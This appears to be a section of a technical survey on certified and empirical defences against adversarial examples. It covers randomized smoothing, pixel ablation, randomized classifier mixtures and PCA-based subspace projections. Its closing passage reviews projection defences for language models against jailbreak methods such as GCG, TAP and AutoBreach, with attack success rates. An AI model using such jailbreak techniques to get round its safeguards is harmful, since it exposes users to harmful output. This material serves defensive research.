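| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected, k = 450 | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
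| House numbers | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| House numbers | Projected, k = 150 | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

The 10¹²⁰²-fold improvement in volume is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so balls with the two CIFAR-10 volumes would have radii of about 0.5 and 1.2. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the worst-case radius, R, is similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing.

The extra volume does cover some real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected CIFAR-10 network using only the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance. These attacks succeeded about as often as ordinary ones when allowed roughly four times the usual ℓ∞ limit. The projection removes them completely. Pal and Vidal's *Certified Defenses Against Near-Subspace Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks* also obtains unbounded certified regions for data near a union of subspaces, without using noise.

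### Deleting pixels at random

If the attacker can change only a few pixels, random subsets of pixels can give a certificate without noise or any limit on L. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k random pixels, mark the others as missing, and classify what is left. The final answer is the most common class over many random subsets. Here d is the number of pixels, and the attacker may change a pixel to any colour.

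Suppose the attacker alters s pixels. Of the C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels, C(d−s, k) avoid all the altered ones, so a random subset misses the whole attack with probability

C(d−s, k)/C(d, k).

If the k pixels chosen at random from the image's d pixels include none of the s pixels the attack changed, the classifier receives the same input as before the attack. The attack can therefore change the probability of any answer by at most Δ = 1 − C(d−s, k)/C(d, k). If a lower bound on the winning answer's probability before the attack exceeds ½ + Δ, no choice of s pixels can change the answer.

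For an MNIST digit, d = 784. With k = 45 and s = 8, a random subset misses all the altered pixels with probability

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.622.

So Δ is 0.378, and the digit has a certificate against eight altered pixels if the classifier classifies it correctly on more than 87.8% of the random subsets. For s = 12, Δ exceeds one half, so with this k no digit can have a certificate against more than 11 altered pixels.

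Levine and Feizi's best settings gave the following results, with 10,000 random subsets per image and 95% confidence:

| Data | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy without the defence | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

A rival method by Guang-He Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values instead of marking them as missing, and its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet. Marking helps because the classifier can distinguish original pixels from missing ones. On MNIST, the strongest attack Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the true robustness may be well above the certificate.

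*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out that a median is only one point on the curve of certified accuracy. That curve can fall steeply. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applies the method to 25 altered pixels, the number in a 5 × 5 patch. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 13.3% when the classifier kept 25 pixels and zero when it kept 50. The accuracy was zero at 50 because the formula then gives a Δ of about 0.72.

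This argument does not work for uniformly random subspaces. Such a subspace removes a non-zero δ completely only if it is perpendicular to δ, which has probability zero for any k ≥ 1. The projection therefore almost surely keeps part of the perturbation, and the defender needs noise or a limit on L to ensure that a small remainder has a small effect. The argument does work for random subsets of pixels, but it gives no certificate if the attacker changes every pixel, even slightly, because s then equals d and Δ is 1.

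### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

A defender who draws a new subspace for each input is using a mixture, which picks one of several classifiers at random. If the attacker knows the mixture but not the pick, the adversarial risk is the average, over inputs, of the highest error probability that an allowed perturbation can produce. Randomness doesn't help against ordinary errors, as *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) notes, but it can help against an attacker who has to choose one perturbation without knowing which classifier will be used.

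Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for the benefit:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching-penny gap.

At a given input, the gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool using a separate perturbation for each, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. It is named after the game of matching pennies, in which a predictable player loses. A mixture beats its best member only if the gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

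Random subspaces can produce a large gap. For the linear scores w·Px with k = 300, the cosine between the best attack directions for two independent draws is typically only k/d, or about 0.1, so a short perturbation chosen to fool one draw will fool few of the others.

If there are only two classes, however, a deterministic classifier can do as well. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture outputs "A". Each threshold α between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that outputs "A" when h(x) > α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk of these classifiers, averaged over all α, is no higher than the mixture's, so at least one is as robust as the mixture. For random subspaces, such a classifier is a vote over all draws. In the linear example, the vote with α = ½ is the original classifier without projection.

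The threshold matters, and so does counting votes instead of averaging scores. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a mixture's risk is never higher than its worst member's. They also construct two linear classifiers whose averaged score is less robust than either classifier alone.

An earlier theorem seems to conflict with Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' result, but it assumes a different attacker. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that a mixture can outperform any given deterministic classifier. The mixture usually uses that classifier and sometimes a second one, which is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker for every input attacked, or for the length of the perturbations,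 whereas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues impose no penalty within the limit ε. With a penalty, an attack that works only some of the time may not be worth making.

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, with weights of 80% and 20%. Against PGD with a limit of 8/255, it scored 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack used the exact average over both networks, so noisy gradients cannot explain the difference. But Dbouk and Shanbhag report that such mixtures later proved more vulnerable than first claimed, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the existing ways of training them as inadequate. Pinot and colleagues also point out that their method provides no certified guarantee.

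With three or more classes, a mixture can have a lower risk than every deterministic classifier. For example, suppose three equally likely inputs from different classes are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 10, and the attacker can move each by up to 5.5. Any two inputs can then reach a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier has to give one answer at each common point, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3. A mixture that chooses evenly between the two possible classes at every common point is right at least half the time on each input, which gives a risk of 1/2.

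In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identify three structural conditions the data must meet for randomness to lower the best achievable risk, and construct several distributions where the reduction is significant. In the triangle example, the inputs must be within 2ε of one another. For perturbations of length ε = 1.74, three images from different classes would have to be at most about 3.5 apart, an eighth of the length of a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image.

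## When does a subspace fitted to the data do better?

A subspace fitted to the data does better than a random one if the inputs hardly vary outside it but the classifier reacts to changes there. Projection then removes part of the attack and almost none of the evidence for the correct class. It does not remove perturbations inside the subspace, and an attacker with similar data can work out which subspace the defender is using.

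### What fitting changes

A uniformly random subspace keeps about k/d of the energy of both images and perturbations, but a fitted one can keep far more of the image. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) found that 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel hold more than 99% of the signal in CIFAR-10 images. A uniformly random subspace of that size would hold about 20%. Noise in a random direction keeps about 20% of its energy in either subspace, so projecting onto the fitted one reduces the ratio of noise length to image length to about 44% of its original value.

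The linear classifier from earlier sections shows what this does to an attack. After projection, the distance to the boundary is |w·Px + b|/‖Pw‖. If the subspace contains x, then Px = x and the distance becomes

r* × ‖w‖/‖Pw‖.

This distance is never less than r*, even against an attacker who knows P, whereas a uniform subspace with k = 300 reduced it to about 0.31r*. The gain depends on how much of w lies outside the subspace, and there is none if w lies entirely inside. If w has no particular relation to the subspace, the distance grows by a factor of about √(d/k), which is 2.3 for k = 600 and d = 3,072.

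Real images lie only near such a subspace. If a CIFAR-10 image of length 27.7 has 1% of its energy outside the subspace, projection discards a part of length 2.8. That is longer than the largest perturbation within the 8/255 limit (1.74), so the discarded part could still affect the decision.

### Why a classifier reacts to directions the data hardly use

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) distinguishes the ambient dimension d, the number of values in an input, from the intrinsic dimension k, the number of directions in which the data vary locally. Three estimators give an intrinsic dimension between 13 and 38 for MNIST, whose ambient dimension is 784, and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, whose ambient dimension is 3,072. An off-manifold attack moves an input in the remaining g = d − k directions, in which the training data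 hardly vary.

The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on m clusters of data. The clusters all vary in the same k directions, but each has its own fixed random shift, whose entries have variance τ². The weights of each first-layer neuron are a weighted sum of training inputs, so they contain some of these shifts. On ordinary data, the contribution of these shifts to the neuron's output behaves like a constant, because every input from a cluster has the same shift, but an attacker can change that contribution by perturbing the input.

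Let c be the smaller class's share of the clusters. Apart from constants, an off-manifold attack then succeeds with

- an ℓ2 length of k/(cτ√(mg)), and
- an ℓ∞ size of k√(log g)/(cτg).

The assumptions limit τ² to the order of k/d. At that limit, as d grows, the ℓ∞ bound goes to zero, but the ℓ2 bound levels off at about √(k/m)/c, the same order as the bound for attacks within the k data directions. The assumptions also exclude the datasets that motivate the theorem. For two clusters, the assumptions require gτ² to exceed about 2,870, and the shifts must be short compared with the cluster means, whose squared length is k, so k would have to be at least in the thousands.

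The experiments are better evidence for real images. Haldar and colleagues padded MNIST digits with grey borders, which add dimensions but no information. As the border grew, the ℓ2 perturbation length needed to make networks trained on the padded digits misclassify them fell, then levelled off. In a test on photographs of dogs and churches, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack fell as resolution rose from 64 to 320 pixels a side, although the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed. However, a fixed ℓ∞ limit allows perturbations five times as long in ℓ2 norm at the higher resolution, so this test does not isolate the effect of the dimension gap.

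Projecting onto the k shared directions would completely remove the attack in the theorem. Projecting onto the principal components might not, because the attack direction combines the clusters' shifts. These shifts differ between clusters, so the data as a whole vary strongly along that direction, and principal component analysis (PCA) would tend to keep it.

### How concentrated the data must be

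Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate on a very small volume. They scale inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1. Let V be the region that the classifier assigns to some class, and S the part of V at least ε from its edge, where no perturbation of length ε can change the answer. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, gives

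vol(V)^(1/d) ≥ vol(S)^(1/d) + ε vol(ball)^(1/d).

Since V fits inside the ball, vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d vol(V) ≤ e^(−εd) vol(V). If the classifier is robust on all but a share δ of the data, S must contain a share 1 − δ of the inputs for at least one class.

For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, S has less than 10⁻¹³³ of the volume of V. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has an even smaller share of the unit ball's volume, yet it is nearly as wide in every direction. The theorem therefore does not imply that robustly classifiable data lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

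Pal and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates on its own set and seldom produces inputs within 2ε of another class's set. Their general proof gives no practical way to find the classifier, but they construct a robust classifier for data near a union of subspaces, one per class. This model is more flexible than a single subspace, which must contain the differences between classes and therefore also the perturbations that resemble them.

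The classifier approximates an input x as a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. To find those images, it solves a convex problem with a geometric form:

1. Build the polytope of all vectors v with |sᵢ·v| ≤ 1 for every training image sᵢ.
2. Multiply x by a constant λ and find the nearest point of the polytope.
3. Note which of the inequalities hold with equality at that point, and let the corresponding training images vote.

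Inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face of the polytope have the same voters, so they get the same answer. These inputs form a polyhedron that can extend far in some directions, so some very large perturbations in those directions can leave the answer unchanged.

Pal and colleagues compared this certificate with randomized smoothing on MNIST digits scaled to length 1. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10% at a perturbation length of about 0.06. They also attacked that network using only perturbations inside the new classifier's certified polyhedra, where the new classifier's predictions cannot change. At a length of about 0.4, the smoothed network's accuracy under this attack was below 10%. The comparison favours the new method because it tests only the region that method certifies, and smoothing covers some perturbations that the new method does not. The construction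 also assumes that training images lie exactly on the subspaces, but real photographs do not.

### Seven directions found from the network

The subspace can also come from the network. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, did this for a network with two convolutional and two linear layers that classifies 99.48% of MNIST test digits correctly. For each image, they take the change that each ReLU layer makes to its input and carry it back to pixel space through the transposed weights of the earlier layers, which gives one direction per ReLU layer. The network has seven ReLU layers after they rewrote its max-pooling steps using ReLUs, so each image has its own seven-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space.

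AutoAttack, limited to a tenth of the image's length, succeeded on 28.01% of digits. Johnson and Rim then removed the part of each perturbation inside the seven-dimensional subspace and tested it again:

| Removed from the perturbation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.01% |
| A random seven-dimensional subspace (median of five trials) | 25.42% |
| The seven directions found from the network | 9.20% |

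The beta law predicts the random subspace's weak effect, since seven random dimensions contain only about 0.9% of a perturbation's energy on average. The small drop probably comes from perturbations that had barely crossed the boundary.

This shows where the harmful part of these perturbations lies, but a defender could not apply the same operation, because it requires separating the perturbation from the image. Removing the seven directions from the whole input would also remove the image's component along them, and the attacker could then attack the modified classifier. Johnson and Rim instead use related directions in the network's output to penalise sensitivity during training. This raised accuracy at the same attack size from 71.47% to 88.47%, while adversarial training with 40 gradient steps reached 93.69%. They tested only MNIST and give no certificate.

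### Principal components as a defence

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), by Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues, describes the original defence of this kind, which keeps the first k principal components and trains the classifier on them. They tested it on a linear classifier that recognises human activities from sensor data. With k = 70, the success rate of a white-box attack of size 0.5 fell from 77.3% to 48.3%. To cause errors on 90% of inputs, the attacker needed a perturbation of 0.93 instead of 0.65, which is about 1.4 times as large (Bhagoji and colleagues call the increase twofold). On MNIST, using 70 components slightly raised accuracy on clean digits, from 97.47% to 97.52%.

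Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked the defence the same year in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, built targeted attacks against all 26 models they had trained, and concluded that the defence was not secure. Reducing the dimension made a small fully connected network harder to fool, but the network remained less secure than an undefended convolutional network. Reducing the dimension didn't help a convolutional network. Attacks confined to the leading components also defeated a related defence, because they left the later components unchanged.

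An attacker can learn a fitted subspace without querying the classifier, because anyone with similar images can compute nearly the same leading components. Any protection must therefore come from the subspace's geometry rather than its secrecy.

*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019), by Malhar Jere and colleagues, cites both 2017 papers as showing that PCA works against certain attacks on smaller datasets, and adapts it to ImageNet by treating each row of an image as a separate axis. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), however, argues that image classification needs too much detail for such a large reduction in dimension. It applies the idea to novelty detection, where a system only has to recognise inputs that do not belong to one known class.

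### Choosing a subspace that admits less

If the attacker can always use the subspace, the defender should prefer one that lets little through. Under an ℓ∞ limit, subspaces of the same dimension differ in this respect. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues measure the difference by the ∞→2 norm of the projector,

‖P‖_(∞→2) = the largest ‖Pδ‖ over all δ whose entries are at most 1 in magnitude.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can choose a perturbation δ whose projection has length up to ε times this norm. The norm also equals the largest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) of any unit vector in the subspace, because the best δ matches the signs of such a vector's entries.

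The norm lies between √k and √d. It can't exceed √d, the longest δ allowed, and it can't be below √k, because perturbations with random signs have an average surviving energy of exactly k. A subspace made of k coordinates reaches the lower limit. A uniform one has a norm of at least about 0.8√d for any k, by the sign calculation in the section on attackers who know the subspace. For one CIFAR-10 colour channel, with d = 1,024 and k = 200, the figures are:

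| Subspace | ∞→2 norm | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| 200 coordinates | 14.1 | Depends on the data |
| Fitted by Awasthi and colleagues | 19 to 21 | More than 99% |
| Uniformly random | At least about 25.5 | About 20% |
| Whole space | 32 | 100% |

The fitted subspace is better than the uniform one in both columns. However, these figures apply to images written as sums of wave patterns (the discrete cosine transform), with the attacker's limit applied to each wave's coefficient and not to each pixel. This makes a large difference because a uniform change in brightness is a single wave coefficient, but in pixels it is the vector (1, …, 1)/√d, whose ℓ1 norm is √d. Any subspace containing this vector has the worst possible norm under a pixel limit, and the leading principal component of a photograph collection is usually close to it.

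Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, but a convex relaxation gives an upper bound at most about 1.25 times the true value. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subspace whose norm and squared reconstruction error are within constant factors of those of the best robust subspace.

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the norm ‖P‖_(∞→2) to convert ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ certificates. If the classifier takes only Px as input and has a certified ℓ2 radius R, its ℓ∞ radius is at least R/‖P‖_(∞→2). For the same R, reducing the norm from 32 to 20 makes this guaranteed ℓ∞ radius 1.6 times as large.

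They also combine PCA with randomized smoothing, much as projected randomized smoothing does. Noise confined to k dimensions has a length of about σ√k instead of σ√d, so training can use a larger σ before the noise overwhelms the image. When certifying at least 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 1, their method had a clean accuracy of about 65%, compared with about 50% for the earlier smoothing method they tested. The earlier method was better at very small radii, because PCA itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

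### Sparse components

For k = 1, limiting the ∞→2 norm means looking for a direction with a small ℓ1 norm that still captures much of the variance. This is a form of sparse PCA, which builds each component from a few input values. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, by Killian Steunou, Théo Druilhe and Sigurd Saue, compares it with ordinary PCA. If W is the matrix of components and a linear classifier has score u·Wx + b, the exact certified ℓ∞ radius is

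|u·Wx + b| / ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

Sparse components reduce the denominator. On MNIST, a component of ℓ2 length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of at most 6.3 if it uses 5% of the 784 pixels, and up to 28 if it uses all of them. Sparsity doesn't change a component's ℓ2 length if the method fixes that length at 1, although the paper argues that sparsity also improves the ℓ2 certificate.

The experiments used 100 to 200 components followed by a small nonlinear network. On MNIST, a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, the sparse version scored around 70% and the ordinary one was close to chance. The gap was wider under PGD with 40 steps and under a variant with momentum. Sparse components also did better on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, though only slightly under the Square attack with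 5,000 queries. The advantage was smaller under ℓ2 limits, which is consistent with the certificate.

These gradient attacks were fair tests because the projection is fixed and linear, so the attacker can differentiate through it exactly. But the comparison omits adversarial training and an undefended convolutional network, the baseline that PCA failed to beat in 2017.

### Projecting the embeddings of language models

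Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and two recent defences project these embeddings in opposite ways. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove the leading principal component. If X is the matrix whose rows are a sentence's final token embeddings, and v₁ is the direction in which they have the most energy, their method replaces X with

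X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

and fine-tunes the model with this step in place. They argue that a dominant direction gives attackers an easy way across decision boundaries, and that spreading the embeddings more evenly removes it. Across eight language datasets, the method improved robustness on most tasks with similar accuracy before the attack. Removing more than one component made that accuracy plummet. The result is a warning against equating variance with evidence, since here the direction with the most variance was the one worth discarding. An attacker also has some influence over v₁, because the method computes it from the attacked sentence.

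*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) keeps leading components instead. It defends both language models and vision-language models, which also accept images, against jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model produce harmful output). It computes the covariance of the embeddings and discards directions whose variance is no larger than random noise would produce. It then keeps the remaining directions that are least affected by attacks, according to a stability score, and projects each input's embedding onto them without retraining the model.

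The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced harmful output, as judged by an automatic toxicity classifier. GCG uses gradients to find text that triggers such output, TAP repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and AutoBreach searches for effective wordplay.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: no defence | Llama-3.1-8B: EigenShield | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: no defence | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: EigenShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
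| Standard jailbreaks | 55.62 | 4.18 | 81.61 | 19.20 |
| GCG | 85.67 | 16.92 | 82.17 | 21.09 |
| TAP | 88.12 | 19.65 | 80.43 | 23.71 |
| AutoBreach | 89.53 | 21.06 | 85.37 | 25.19 |

On LLaVA, a vision-language model, the best rival defence allowed 24.73% of the standard attacks. Darabi and colleagues call the last three attacks adaptive, but these are general-purpose jailbreak methods. The paper describes no version that optimises through the projection or targets the directions the projection keeps. It also does not score the quality of answers to ordinary requests, which matters because a model whose answers had become incoherent would also produce little harmful output.

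The theory has similar gaps. The main theorem on removing attacks assumes that the perturbation is perpendicular to the true signal subspace, so projecting onto that subspace removes it by definition. According to another theorem, the estimated subspace converges to the true one as the dimension and the number of samples grow in proportion. But in the standard model of signals in noise, which the paper uses, each estimated direction stays at a fixed angle from the true one. In the measurements, keeping more directions made attacks less successful, which does not quite fit the explanation either.

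Darabi and colleagues simulated how overlap between the attack and the signal affects the defence. Projection reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 5% when the two subspaces were perpendicular, to 20% when the smallest angle between them was 60 degrees, and to 45% at 30 degrees. They acknowledge that no projection can stop an attack aligned with the directions it preserves.
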